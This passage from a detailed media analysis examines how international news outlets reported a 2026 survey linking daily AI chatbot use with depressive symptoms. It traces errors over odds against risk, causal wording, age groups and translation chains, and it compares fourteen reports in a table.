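MediaOne was less careful about how people used AI. Its headline is about emotional support, which the survey did not measure. It reported no link among people who used AI "mainly" for education or work, but the survey had no such group. Respondents ticked every purpose that applied, and the totals imply that at least 35% of daily users ticked both work and personal use. Perlis and colleagues found that work and school use had no significant association once the model included personal use. MediaOne also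 compared people who "depended on chatbots for personal support" with people who did not use them. The paper compares AI users with non-users by how often they used AI, not by what they used it for.

Another sentence in MediaOne's report indirectly supports the causal reading that Halpern cautioned against. MediaOne reported that researchers had observed that "heavier use was associated with more intense symptoms". Epidemiologists call this pattern a dose-response relationship and treat it as some evidence of causation, because harmful things usually do more harm in larger amounts.

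The paper gives little support for such a pattern among the heaviest users. The estimate for people who used AI several times a day (0.86 points) was lower than the estimate for daily users (1.08), though the two are too close to rank. Symptoms might still rise between occasional and daily use and then level off, which would fit the researchers' phrase "greater levels of AI use".

How often people use AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it, and the survey did not record how long they spent. Someone who asks a chatbot for two recipes in a day would count as using it several times a day, while someone who spends three hours each night in a single conversation would count as using it once a day.

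Even if depressive symptoms rose steadily with each level of AI use, that would not show whether the symptoms or the AI use came first. If low mood leads people to use AI, those with the lowest mood might well use it most, and the same pattern would appear even if AI had harmed no one.

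## Turkey and Malaysia: one agency dispatch and three Malaysian reports

Malaysian news sites published at least three reports on the study. A Turkish news agency wrote one and a German agency wrote another. The third is similar enough to the Turkish report to suggest that its writer had read it. None of the three includes an interview or names any of the paper's eight authors, so their mistakes probably came from misreading the paper rather than from anything a researcher told a reporter.

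### The Anadolu dispatch and its copies

Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, wrote the shortest report as a dispatch for other outlets to reprint. The fullest copy is Malay Mail's *Daily dose of AI?* (2026), which has an Istanbul dateline of 22 January and the credit "Bernama-Anadolu". Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, presumably received the text from Anadolu and passed it on to Malaysian newsrooms. The study came out at midnight Malaysian time, at the start of 22 January, so the story went through two agencies and a news site within a day.

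El.kz, an information site in Kazakhstan, published another copy, *Daily AI chatbot use linked to 30% higher depression risk*. It credits Anadolu and does not mention Bernama. Its text matches Bernama's almost word for word, apart from spelling and the attribution in the first sentence, so the shared wording is almost certainly Anadolu's.

Searches found no page from Anadolu itself, no Bernama page and no version in Turkish. It is unknown whether Anadolu described the study to Turkish readers, or how.

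### Five sentences, checked against the paper

Anadolu's dispatch has five sentences and about 130 words. In the first sentence, the agency wrote that Americans who "chat with" AI daily "face significantly higher depression rates than occasional users".

"Chat with" is a small change, since chatbots are probably how most people use generative AI. It does suggest that people use AI for company, whereas the survey measured how often they *used* it at all, and nearly half of the daily users said they used it for work. "Significantly" is more misleading, because most newspaper readers would take it to mean that the difference is large, while the paper uses the word in its statistical sense.

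Anadolu's comparison with "occasional users" is wrong. Perlis and colleagues compared users' average scores with those of people who never used AI. Their odds ratio appears to compare daily users with everyone else, 60.6% of whom never used AI. Anadolu left out the non-users, which made the study sound like a test of heavy against light use. A reader might conclude that cutting back to a few times a week would help.

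In the second sentence, Anadolu quoted the Key Points on "modest increases in depressive symptoms" but put the figure in its own words, with the researchers "noting" that the odds of at least moderate depression had "jumped" 30 per cent. The researchers had written "30% greater", so "jumped" was Anadolu's word for a finding they had called "modest".

The third sentence correctly gives the sample size and the shares of daily and heavier users. It also gives the survey dates as April to May 2025. Neither the Key Points nor JAMA's press notice includes those months, so the writer had probably opened the abstract or the full paper, both of which include the results for each age group.

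Anadolu nevertheless wrote in its fourth sentence that younger users "appeared particularly vulnerable to the mental health effects". The claim about age came from the mistaken line in the Key Points, but the word "vulnerable" did not. Perlis and colleagues used it for people prone to delusions and for groups that future studies might identify, not for younger users.

Anadolu undercut this claim later in the same sentence, saying it was unclear whether AI causes depression or whether depressed people "simply seek out more digital interaction". If the second explanation is right, there may be no mental health effects for anyone to be vulnerable to. A stronger association in one age group would then mean that depressed people of that age turn to AI more readily than depressed people of other ages.

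This caveat is still the best part of the dispatch. The press notice had included only the question of whether the associations were causal, with no alternative explanations. Anadolu described reverse causation, in which depression leads to AI use, in plain language. The writer either took the idea from the paper's limitations section or thought of it independently.

"Digital interaction" is a little too broad, though. Perlis and colleagues found no correlation between AI use and social media use, and one might expect a correlation if depressed people were drawn to screens in general. Reverse causation fits their results better if depressed people are looking for something that AI offers and social media does not, such as an immediate, private reply.

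The last sentence of Anadolu's dispatch follows the press notice clause by clause. After the call to test for causation, JAMA had asked for work to "explain heterogeneous effects". Few readers would have understood that phrase, and Anadolu reworded it clearly as a need to "explain why effects vary across different age groups". But it kept the word "effects", which hints at causation, as it did in the notice.

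### Two headlines for the same text

Malay Mail gave the dispatch the headline "Daily dose of AI? US study links chatbot use to higher depression risk". El.kz used "Daily AI chatbot use linked to 30% higher depression risk, US study finds".

The word "risk" does not appear in the dispatch, but both headlines contain "higher depression risk", "chatbot use" and "US study". Both editors may have started from a headline that Anadolu supplied. If so, El.kz, which changed almost nothing in the text, may have printed the headline unchanged, while Malay Mail or Bernama added the joke about a daily dose. The two editors may also have chosen the same stock words independently. Without Anadolu's own page, there is no way to tell, so it would be unfair to blame El.kz for the error in its headline.

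The headline on El.kz's page wrongly presents 30% higher odds as 30% higher risk. Daily users were only about 20% more likely to reach the threshold for at least moderate symptoms. The text below it correctly uses "odds". Malay Mail's headline avoids the error because it gives no number.

Even without the number, "risk" does not fit this survey well. Epidemiologists define risk as the probability that someone will develop a condition over some period, and they measure it by following people who do not yet have the condition. Perlis and colleagues counted people who already had symptoms when they answered, and some may have had them since before ChatGPT existed.

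Malay Mail also used Anadolu's first sentence as the caption to a stock photograph, so readers saw the higher rates of depression in the headline, the caption and the opening sentence before they reached the word "modest".

### How much of the loss was due to length

About 40 of the dispatch's 130 words concern what the researchers did not know, a far larger share than in Geo.tv's longer article, which included no caveat about cause.

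But those words are all in the last two sentences. News agencies usually put the main facts first so that editors can cut from the bottom. Cutting those two sentences would have removed every doubt about cause and kept the claim about "significantly higher depression rates". Malay Mail and El.kz both printed all five sentences.

Anadolu also did not mention that the respondents came from online panels or that "depression" meant a score on a questionnaire. The dispatch had no room for some of this, but it could have included the size of the difference, because Perlis and colleagues listed the plain percentages in their table of participants. "Symptoms were at least moderate in 32% of daily users and 26% of other adults" is 15 words long, one fewer than Anadolu's opening claim about depression rates. It would have given readers the actual rates with the right comparison group, and Anadolu would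 not have needed the word "jumped".

### The Star and "chatbot dependency"

On 29 January, a week after Malay Mail's report, The Star published a longer one by the German news agency dpa, headlined "Survey suggests link between chatbot dependency and depression". "Suggests link" is appropriately cautious about cause, but the survey measured only how often people used AI, not whether they were dependent on it. A measure of dependency would need to cover, for example, whether people had tried to cut down and failed, or felt distressed when they could not use a chatbot. An accountant whose employer has built a chatbot into the office software could truthfully answer "multiple times a day" without being dependent on it.

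The word probably came from the earlier analysis of ChatGPT conversations that Perlis and colleagues cited in their introduction. That analysis found signs of dependence only in "a subset of users with prolonged daily use", while briefer interactions were associated with improved well-being. According to dpa, the analysis had shown "AI users" retreating from social engagement and tending towards dependence on chatbots. The agency omitted both the restriction to a subset and the association with improved well-being.

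The dpa report attributed the point to "previous analysis", but the headline writer seems to have mistaken it for a result of the new survey. Other wording on the page may have encouraged the mistake, since the text refers to "overuse" and the photo caption says that AI is "proving too influential" for some people. No other copy of the dpa report has turned up, so either dpa or The Star could have written the headline.

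The word "overuse" is also a distortion. dpa reported that the researchers likened "the effects of overuse" to those seen for social media. Perlis and colleagues compared their results with research on social media, but immediately added that most of that research, like their own, is "cross-sectional and correlative". They also cited two randomised trials in which giving up social media improved people's mood only slightly. Their comparison was partly an admission of how little such surveys can prove, but dpa presented it as a warning.

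### A comparison that the researchers did not make

The largest factual error in dpa's text is a comparison that the paper does not contain. The agency reported that people who used AI "for personal use several times a day" were more inclined to report feeling depressed than people who "restrict their AI use to the office".

Perlis and colleagues compared frequent users with non-users, and people who ticked "personal use" with people who did not. Neither comparison isolates people who used AI only at work.

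The group that used AI only at work must also have been small. At most 277 of the 2,152 daily users could have belonged to it, because the rest ticked the box for personal use. Among all AI users, the maximum is about 1,540 out of 9,500, assuming that nobody who answered "never" went on to tick a purpose. A comparison would have been possible with those numbers, but hard to interpret, because people who use AI only at work all have jobs, many depressed people do not, and the models did not adjust for employment.

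The mistake probably came from the study's discussion section, where the researchers suggested that heavier use might go along with worse mental health, "particularly outside of work or school tasks". dpa's first sentence, about people who "frequently consult artificial intelligence outside work", is a fair paraphrase of this. In the next sentence, the agency seems to have added the comparison group that "outside work" suggests. Readers could easily have concluded that AI is harmless at work, but the survey had only found no statistically significant association with work use.

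In a smaller slip, dpa called the survey "two-month-long", though it ran from 20 April to 27 May, a little over five weeks. Someone may have read "April and May" as two whole months.

### Both age groups, without comment

Of the three audiences, only The Star's readers could have noticed the contradiction over age. dpa quoted the Key Points sentence, which gave the 30% figure and mentioned "younger users". Two paragraphs later, it quoted the researchers as saying that the odds were 50% greater for daily users aged 45 to 64. If the association was strongest among younger people, the figure for a middle-aged group should not be well above the 30% for everyone.

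The agency did not comment on this. Between the two quotations it placed a third, in which the researchers said that daily use was more common among "younger adults". The third quotation is about who uses AI, not who is depressed, but readers could easily think it confirms the first because it comes straight after it.

dpa had relied on direct quotation where Anadolu paraphrased. As a result it repeated the researchers' error exactly, but it also printed the number that exposes it. A reader of Anadolu's dispatch had no means of finding the mistake without going to the paper.

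dpa wrote that the survey could not show whether AI use was a "potential symptom or cause of depression". This caveat is shorter than Anadolu's and just as clear, but it comes in the sixth of eight paragraphs. The last two cover chatbot dependence and studies linking social media and streaming apps with depression in adolescents, although the survey had no participants under 18.

### An explainer with a question for a headline

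The third report, Free Malaysia Today's *Could daily AI chatbot use be linked to higher depression symptoms?*, appeared on 11 February, three weeks after the paper. It is an explainer that credits no agency, so the site presumably wrote its own headline. The headline presents the link between daily use and depressive symptoms as uncertain, although the survey did find one, at least a weak one. The uncertainty was over whether one caused the other, which most of the article discusses.

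The paragraphs on the survey present the same facts as Anadolu's dispatch in nearly the same order, and some of the phrases match.

| Point | Perlis and colleagues, Key Points | Anadolu, as printed in Malay Mail | Free Malaysia Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heaviest users | "multiple times per day" | "multiple times throughout their day" | "multiple times throughout the day" |
| Age | "particularly among younger users" | "appeared particularly vulnerable" | "appeared more vulnerable" |
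| The odds | "30% greater" | "jumped 30 per cent" | "rising by about 30%" |
| Why depressed people might use AI more | no explanation | "seek out more digital interaction" | "seek digital interaction" |

The phrase "digital interaction" is the strongest evidence of copying, because it does not appear in the paper and is an unusual way to describe using a chatbot. Judging by this wording, the writer probably worked from the dispatch or Malay Mail's reprint of it.

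If so, the writer improved some of the wording. "Depression rates" became "rates of depressive symptoms", and "jumped" became "rising", which still suggests a change over time but a less dramatic one. Younger respondents were now more vulnerable "to the association", which makes no literal sense, but the writer may have been trying to avoid Anadolu's "effects". The explainer still included the claim about younger people and did not mention the figure for ages 45 to 64.

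Free Malaysia Today explained reverse causation twice, once alongside the survey's results and again in its conclusions, where it said that people who already feel low may be more likely to reach for "digital companions". It was the only one of the three outlets to make this point at the end. The article repeatedly cites "experts" and once mentions what researchers "generally agree" on, but names no one. Some of its advice is sensible, such as talking to a friend or a health professional if AI becomes one's main source of emotional support.

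### The separate survey of young people

The explainer also cited a second survey from the same journal, clearly labelled as separate. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, drawn from panels that recruit by random sampling. The researchers asked if they had turned to generative AI for guidance when "feeling sad, angry, or nervous", and 13.1% said they had.

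Free Malaysia Today correctly reported this as about one in eight. It then wrote that "over 65%" used chatbots this way at least monthly and that more than 90% found the advice helpful, without repeating that both figures apply only to the 13.1%. Those who did so at least monthly were about 9% of all the young people surveyed. Free Malaysia Today's wording is ambiguous, whereas Geo.tv made a similar but outright mistake by applying a percentage of daily users to everyone.

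The site also wrote that people aged 18 to 21 were "especially likely" to seek this kind of help. McBain and colleagues did find a higher rate in that group, 22.2%, but advised caution because it included only 147 respondents. The overall rate may also be out of date. In June, Gotkine (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* that almost one in five adolescents used chatbots for this purpose.

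Unlike the first survey, the second asked about emotional advice. But it didn't measure depression, so it can't show whether young people who ask chatbots for such advice are more depressed than those who don't. Free Malaysia Today mentioned it shortly after the line about younger respondents being more vulnerable, and together the two passages suggest that young people are confiding in chatbots and becoming depressed. The surveys' age ranges overlap only from 18 to 21, and the January paper found no significant association between AI use and depression among people aged 18 to 24.

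The youth survey is more useful as support for the explainer's own point about reverse causation. The question was about turning to AI when already sad, angry or nervous, so everyone who answered yes was describing a bad mood that came before the chatbot. This shows that some people go to AI because they feel low. It does not settle what happened among the adults in the January survey, because feeling sad is not the same as being depressed and the youth survey's respondents were mostly teenagers. The survey appears a few lines below the explainer's first mention of reverse causation, but the explainer does not connect the two.

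### Three reports in agreement

All three Malaysian reports said the link was strongest among younger users, but they did not confirm this independently. dpa quoted the Key Points, Anadolu almost certainly paraphrased them, and Free Malaysia Today probably paraphrased Anadolu, so all three versions go back to the same four words in the paper.

The reports also all offered the same two explanations, that AI use leads to depression or that depression leads to AI use. None mentioned that a confounder might explain both, although David Ellis had raised that possibility in the Science Media Centre comments. A reader given only two explanations would assume that either AI use or depression must directly cause the other, which the survey had not shown.

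## Lebanon and Russia: two reports and the chains behind them

The English-language news site 961 Today published two reports on the study about a week apart. The January report omitted the caveat about causation, while the February one opened with it. The site is probably Lebanese, since 961 is Lebanon's dialling code, but searches found no page that confirms this.

961 Today's *Do frequent conversations with artificial intelligence raise the risk of depression?* (2026) appeared on 24 January. It cites "Medical Express" and ends with the credit "Erm News". 961 Today's *Does excessive use of artificial intelligence increase the likelihood of depression?* (2026) has the same credit but cites Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. It has no date, but its picture is in a folder for February 2026. If the long number in the picture's file name is a timestamp in Microsoft's .NET format, it corresponds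 to 1 February.

"Medical Express" is almost certainly Medical Xpress, a science news site that republishes HealthDay's stories. "Erm News" is probably Erem News, an Arabic-language site in the United Arab Emirates. Both misspellings make sense if someone was translating from Arabic, which usually omits short vowels and in which "Xpress" and "Express" look the same. The February report also calls an American doctor named Mill Brown "Mel Brown", and Arabic writers would spell Mill and Mel alike. Both reports were therefore probably written in English, translated into Arabic and then translated back into English before 961 Today published them.

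### HealthDay's original and the WINK News copy

The January report's content came from HealthDay. It quotes Sunny Tang, the outside psychiatrist HealthDay quoted, and lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in HealthDay's order, omitting only Microsoft Copilot. Medical Xpress's page has not been found, so the only evidence for its place in the chain is 961 Today's attribution.

The best copy of HealthDay's report is on the website of Sartin's Discount Drugs, a pharmacy in Gulfport, Mississippi. *Spending A Lot Of Time With AI Chatbots?* (2026), posted on 22 January, has HealthDay's copyright notice at the bottom. It opens with a question about whether readers spend hours chatting with AI programs, followed by "Odds are you might be suffering from depression."

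The website of WINK News, a Florida television station, has a version that also credits HealthDay, in which the line reads "Most likely, you are suffering from depression." HealthDay therefore wrote the original claim, and someone who reworked the text removed "might", its only word of doubt.

The claim was wrong before anyone reworked it. "Odds are" means "more likely than not," but only 32% of daily users scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The odds ratio was 1.29, and it would have had to be about 2.9 for that share to pass half. Even an odds ratio of 1.92, the top of the confidence interval for people aged 45 to 64, would bring the share to only about 40%, assuming that age group had the same base rate as the whole sample. HealthDay's "might" makes its sentence too muddled to be plainly false, but WINK told all heavy users that they probably have an illness.

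WINK's text looks like a translation of a translation. Its wording differs from HealthDay's even in direct quotations, which an editor would have no reason to change. Tang's remark that "a lot of people are feeling more and more isolated these days" became "many people feel increasingly isolated lately". WINK also calls Tang "he", and it printed her statement that companies should keep people with mental illness in "the forefront" as "They should be kept in… The highlight is that".

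Spanish is a plausible intermediate language. Its verbs need no pronoun and do not show gender, so a translation program could easily turn "said" into "he said". The usual Spanish for "odds are", *lo más probable es que*, translates literally as "most likely". Other headlines on the same page, such as "Netflix revolutionizes: New app with vertical videos, already in testing!", also read like translated Spanish. No Spanish version has turned up to confirm this.

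WINK's text is almost certainly a reworked version of HealthDay's. The pharmacy's copy quotes the paper by Perlis and colleagues word for word, while WINK's does not. The pharmacy's copy also quotes Tang as talking about "persuading loneliness", probably a transcription error, where WINK's has "coping with loneliness". Someone reworking the text is more likely to have corrected the nonsensical phrase than to have introduced it.

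WINK's page therefore includes some wording under HealthDay's name that HealthDay did not write. HealthDay wrote that daily users were 30% more likely to "have" at least moderate levels of depression, not to "suffer from" them, and it accurately quoted the opening of the paper's discussion section.

HealthDay made other mistakes of its own. It gave people aged 45 to 64 a "54% higher risk" and those aged 25 to 44 "32% higher odds", as if the two words were interchangeable. Both figures come from odds ratios. The corresponding increases in risk are roughly 35% to 39% and 20% to 24%, depending on the base rate. WINK's version uses "risk" for both, which makes the second figure wrong too.

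HealthDay also presented a condition in the paper as a finding. It wrote that the results "indicate that" some people may be more apt to experience depressive symptoms associated with AI use. In the paper, "indicate that" follows an "if". Perlis and colleagues suggested studying the reasons for the age differences if some people are more susceptible.

HealthDay (2026) published a separate report for health professionals on 30 January, which is much more accurate about the size of the association. It describes symptoms as "modestly but statistically significantly greater", as the paper does, and gives the coefficients. But it omits the caveat about cause that the public version included. It ends by quoting the researchers' comparison with social media, but leaves out their admission that most social media research is also cross-sectional.

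### How "significantly" became "closely"

The changes in 961 Today's January report are easiest to see beside the two HealthDay texts.

| Passage | HealthDay, reprinted by Sartin's Discount Drugs | HealthDay, as printed by WINK News | 961 Today, 24 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to heavy users | "Odds are you might be suffering from depression" | "Most likely, you are suffering from depression" | absent |
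| The association | "significantly associated" | "significantly associated" | "closely associated" |
| What daily users were 30% more likely to do | "have" depression | "suffer from" depression | "suffer from" depression |
| Figure for ages 45 to 64 | "54% higher risk" | "54% higher risk" | absent |
| Whether AI is the cause | "hard to tell" | "difficult to know" | absent |
| Pronoun for Tang | she | he | she |

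961 Today's text is unlikely to have come by way of WINK's, although both use "suffer from". Arabic and Spanish both commonly use a verb meaning "suffer" for having an illness, so two translators could have chosen it separately. The pronouns also point to separate routes. Arabic verbs show the gender of the speaker, which would explain why Tang is still "she" in 961 Today's report.

"Closely associated" is the most serious change in wording, because 961 Today printed it as a direct quotation from the research team. The researchers had written "significantly associated" in the statistical sense, which concerns whether chance could explain a result. How closely two things are associated depends instead on how much knowing one helps in guessing the other.

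A very weak association can be statistically significant if the sample is large enough, because chance differences shrink as samples grow. In a simple random sample of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant. With 20,847 people, about 0.014 is enough, although the weighting in this survey would raise that threshold somewhat. A correlation of 0.014 would mean that AI use accounted for about 0.02% of the variation in depression scores.

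The word "closely" is wrong, since the correlation between daily use and PHQ-9 score in this survey was about 0.05. A correlation of that size would not have been statistically significant in a survey of 1,000 people, although the association would have been just as close. Perlis and colleagues described the associations as "generally modest" in their next sentence.

The change was probably innocent. A translator who took "significantly" to mean "considerably" would look for an Arabic phrase for a strong link. A common one, *irtibat wathiq*, literally means "a close connection". Since both HealthDay texts have "significantly", the change must have come later in the chain.

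The same quotation contains other changes. The researchers' "was common" became "is common", and "We found that" disappeared, so a finding about one sample now reads as a general fact. "Depressive" symptoms became "depression". HealthDay added anxiety and irritability as examples outside the quotation marks, but in 961 Today's version they are inside.

### What else the January report lost

961 Today repeated HealthDay's "30% more likely", which confuses odds with likelihood. The true figure is about 20%. But the outlet added a comparison group that HealthDay had left out, "people who use it less frequently", which is close to the one the researchers used.

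961 Today wrote in its first sentence that researchers had "warned" that "excessive use" of chatbots may be linked to "the emergence of" symptoms of depression and psychological disorders. The survey did not define any amount of use as excessive, and it could not show symptoms emerging. 961 Today also presented the link as uncertain, as Free Malaysia Today's headline did, when the uncertainty was about the cause.

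961 Today then singled out middle-aged adults, as HealthDay had, although the paper is inconsistent about age. HealthDay wrote that age "appears to play a role" and gave figures for two age groups. 961 Today wrote that the results "revealed" such a role, but gave no figures and did not mention people aged 25 to 44.

Readers also never learned that the study was a survey, that everyone in it lived in the United States, how many people took part or which journal published it. Their only clue to the country was the name of Perlis's hospital in Boston. The country mattered for readers in Lebanon because David Harley had doubted that the results would apply in places where people use AI differently.

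HealthDay had reported that the study's design made it hard to tell whether AI was promoting depression or depressed people were turning to AI for solace. Tang agreed, and said that researchers needed "to think in multiple directions". 961 Today's headline asks whether frequent conversations with AI raise the risk of depression, but its report omits all of this, so readers don't learn that the study could not answer the question.

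961 Today kept Tang's suggestion that people with psychological disorders may turn to AI to relieve loneliness. HealthDay presented this as an alternative explanation for the association. Without the caveat, it reads as an extra detail about who is at risk, and few readers would see that it casts doubt on a causal link. Medical Xpress, Erem News or 961 Today could have removed the caveat.

The report ends with a quotation that Tang does not seem to have given. In it, she says that AI products "must be supportive" of people with psychological problems and must have controls against harmful advice. In HealthDay's text, support is part of a question she thought companies should ask themselves, and the controls come from HealthDay's paraphrase of her call for "better guardrails". Someone combined the two into one quotation.

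### An interview in San Francisco

The February report handles causation much better. Its content probably comes from a local television interview with Mill Brown, chief medical officer of Spring Health. KTVU, a station in the San Francisco Bay Area, based its article *AI use linked to higher rates of depressive symptoms* on that interview. The caption of the accompanying video, *Artificial intelligence use linked to higher rates of depressive symptoms, study finds*, describes the study as "published this week", so the interview probably took place within days of 21 January.

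961 Today does not mention KTVU and refers only to "a press interview". But its report makes only the points in the first six paragraphs of KTVU's article, in the same order. Both also wrongly say the study appeared in the Journal of the American Medical Association, which is a different journal from JAMA Network Open, though the same association publishes both. Sputnik could have taken the interview from KTVU directly or from another outlet that had copied it.

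Brown told KTVU that "this study shows correlation, not causation". In 961 Today's version, he says, "The study shows an association, not a causal relationship." The meaning is the same, even though the sentence had probably been translated into Arabic and back. His explanation, also almost unchanged, was that it was not yet known whether people who were already struggling were turning to AI more often, or whether some uses of AI were contributing to their symptoms.

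The caveat about causation was harder to leave out when summarising KTVU's interview than when summarising HealthDay's report. KTVU put it in the third paragraph, Brown called it "the key takeaway", and a summary without it would have had little left to report. HealthDay first mentioned it in the tenth paragraph of a story about a 30% difference. 961 Today opens its report by saying that the study "did not prove" a direct cause, and repeats the point twice.

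One word became stronger in 961 Today's report. Brown had said that people often turn to AI for mental health support, and KTVU wrote that, according to him, this trend "raises concerns". 961 Today quoted him as calling it "alarming". The stronger word may have come from translation back into English, since the Arabic word *muqliq* can mean either "worrying" or "alarming". The quotation marks are harder to excuse, because KTVU had only paraphrased him.

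The claim about the trend is doubtful. According to Brown, previous surveys show that mental health support is one of the most common reasons for using AI, but KTVU did not say which surveys he meant. In the Pew Research Center survey, far fewer US adults had used chatbots for emotional support than for information searches.

Spring Health sells mental health care, largely through employers, so it has a commercial reason to discourage people from using chatbots in place of therapy, as Brown did in the interview. Neither KTVU nor 961 Today told readers what the company sells. Brown's statement about cause is more credible, however, because a claim that chatbots cause depression would have suited his employer better.

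KTVU also reported that the study had found the highest rates of depressive symptoms among people who used AI "primarily for personal reasons". The survey did not identify any such group, and MediaOne's report has the same problem. The claim appears in the second half of KTVU's article. 961 Today's shorter report, which probably came from that article, omits the claim and is therefore more accurate on this point.

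The cut also removed Brown's main worry, that AI might pull people away from friends and family and deepen their isolation. Tang had told HealthDay almost the reverse, that people who already feel isolated may seek out AI. Both could be right, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it reports no measure of isolation. 961 Today published a version of Tang's idea in January but didn't include Brown's in February.

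Neither KTVU nor 961 Today's February report gave the size of the association. KTVU wrote of "higher rates" of reported symptoms and 961 Today of "high rates", which makes the finding sound larger, because a higher rate can still be low. Readers learned that the link might not be causal, but not that it was weak.

### "Suggested title" and the missing Sputnik report

The top of 961 Today's February page has fragments of formatting code, and the label "Suggested title:" appears in front of the headline. Chatbots often produce labels like this when asked to draft or rewrite an article, but a human editor might also have typed it when proposing a headline to a colleague, so it only hints at automated drafting. These leftovers also suggest that nobody looked closely at the page after it went up. The February report, whether or not a program wrote it, includes the caveat that the January one left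 out.

Searches in Russian and Arabic found no Sputnik report on the study, so its version is known only through 961 Today. There is no way to tell whether Sputnik or a later outlet changed "raises concerns" to "alarming", or whether Sputnik credited KTVU. 961 Today's text seems to have come from Arabic, and Sputnik publishes in Arabic, so its report may have been written for Arab readers and never appeared in Russian. The searches also found no coverage by other Russian outlets, though they may have missed some. The only evidence that any Russian outlet covered the study is 961 Today's attribution to Sputnik.

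## How the versions differ and whether wording matters to readers

Three more reports, one Indian and two American, show that an outlet's distance from the researchers had little to do with its accuracy. The Indian report, South First's *Using AI every day?* (2026), gave the fullest statistics of any news report found. It said that 32% of daily users had at least moderate symptoms, against 25.9% of everyone else, and it quoted the researchers on reverse causation. It still made the usual mistake with the odds ratio, writing that daily users were "about 29 percent more likely" to show moderate depression, although its own percentages give 24%. It also misquoted the conclusions of Perlis and colleagues, printing "increases" where they had written "greater" symptoms.

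The headline of Public Health Post's *AI-Generated Depression*, from the United States, names AI as the cause. The text says only "linked" and "associated", but doesn't warn that the survey could not test causation. The article opens with more than 50 mental health crises that The New York Times documented, including three deaths, and then presents the survey as adding to that evidence. It reports that daily users had "notably greater depressive symptoms, such as thoughts of death or suicide". One of the nine PHQ-9 questions is about such thoughts, but the paper gives no separate results for it.

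The other American report, *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds*, comes from MyChesCo, a local news site in Chester County. It draws on an interview that Roy Perlis gave to Medical News Today and quotes him correctly on the odds. It also reports that the researchers described a "dose-response" relationship, but that phrase is not in the paper. If one of the researchers used it in an interview, some of the suggestion of causation in the coverage came from them and not from reporters.

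### Fourteen reports side by side

The table lists reports found through searches, which are not a representative sample of the world's coverage. All fourteen are in English, so the table doesn't show what people read in Turkish, Urdu or Arabic. Several of the reports share a source. "Credited source" means a news outlet, agency or interview named in addition to the study.

| Outlet | Country | Date (2026) | Credited source | Verb in headline | Caveat about cause | Size as stated | Group said to be most affected | Activity blamed |
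|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geo.tv | Pakistan | 21 or 22 Jan (inferred) | none | "causes" | no | none | 45–64 | emotional advice |
| Daily Times | Pakistan | 22 Jan | none | "linked to" | no | none | 45–64 | emotional advice |
| Malay Mail | Malaysia | 22 Jan | Anadolu, Bernama | "links" | yes | odds "jumped 30 per cent" | younger users | chatbots |
| El.kz | Kazakhstan | 22 Jan | Anadolu | "linked to" | yes | "30% higher" risk in headline, odds in text | younger users | chatbots |
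| 961 Today | Lebanon (probably) | 24 Jan | "Medical Express", "Erm News" | "raise the risk" (question) | no | "30% more likely" | middle-aged | "excessive" chatbot use |
| MediaOne | India | 26 Jan | none | "raises concerns" | yes | "more likely" | 45–64 | emotional support |
| The Star | Malaysia | 29 Jan | dpa | "suggests link" | yes | odds 30% greater, 50% at 45–64 | younger users and 45–64 | dependency |
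| KTVU | US | late Jan (inferred) | its own interview | "linked to" | yes | "higher rates" | none | AI use, mainly personal |
| 961 Today | Lebanon (probably) | about 1 Feb (inferred) | Sputnik, "Erm News" | "increase the likelihood" (question) | yes | "high rates" | none | "excessive" AI use |
| Free Malaysia Today | Malaysia | 11 Feb | none | "could … be linked" | yes | odds up about 30% | younger users | chatbots |
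| South First | India | 14 Feb | none | "might be behind" | yes | "29 percent more likely"; 32% against 25.9% | 25–64 | frequent personal use |
| HealthDay, WINK News copy | US | undated | HealthDay | "you are suffering" (opening lines) | yes | "30% more likely" | middle-aged | chatbots |
| Public Health Post | US | undated | none | "AI-Generated" | no | "50% more likely" at 45–64 | 45–64 | personal AI use |
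| MyChesCo | US | undated | Medical News Today | "linked to" | no | odds 30% greater | none | daily personal chatbot use |

Nine of the fourteen reports include a caveat that the survey did not establish causation. The headlines do not reliably show which ones do. Seven headlines use some form of "link", but two of those reports, from Daily Times and MyChesCo, have no caveat. South First's headline uses "might be behind", which suggests a cause, but its text has one of the clearest caveats in the group.

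Reports that said the link might not be causal usually didn't make its size clear. KTVU and 961 Today's February report stressed this caveat but gave no figure. Most of the others gave the 30% figure, as odds or as likelihood. Only South First put the two percentages in its text, the figures a lay reader could most easily use.

The reports also differ on which age group they name. The Anadolu text and the report probably based on it name younger users, The Star has both versions, and six reports name middle-aged people. These differences follow the reports' sources rather than their countries.

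The most common distortion in the table concerns personal use, not the word "causes". Eight of the fourteen versions single out people who use AI for personal reasons, and most of these merge the paper's separate results for frequency and purpose into one finding about frequent personal use. Perlis and colleagues had invited this reading in their discussion section. The two Pakistani reports and MediaOne's narrowed personal use further, to emotional support.

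### Where exaggeration usually starts

Research on health news suggests that exaggerations in news stories often come from press releases. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, and 668 resulting news stories, with the journal articles behind them. They counted a causal claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the journal article's own.

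According to the summary in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, a German analysis of medical news for doctors, a third of the press releases on associations exaggerated the causal claim, as did 39% of the news stories. Sumner and colleagues found that 81% of stories exaggerated when the press release had, compared with 18% when it had not.

JAMA's notice on the AI survey belongs with the press releases that did not exaggerate. Geo.tv and Daily Times still made causal claims, as did Public Health Post in its headline. That is three reports of fourteen, or four if "might be behind" counts, which roughly matches the 18% figure. The match suggests that coverage of this study was ordinary, though with so few reports, gathered by searching, it may be luck. A careful press release seems to prevent most causal exaggeration, but not all of it.

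The method of Sumner and colleagues also cannot detect mistakes in the journal article itself, because they used the article as the standard for accuracy. The claim about "younger users" came straight from the article's Key Points, so an outlet that repeated it would have scored well.

Later work mostly supports the original finding. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with research from UK universities in 2014 and 2015 and again found the connection between press releases and news. Medical journals did somewhat better than universities, but still exaggerated. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined press releases from prominent journals, and the German analysis puts the share with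 exaggerated causal claims at 21%.

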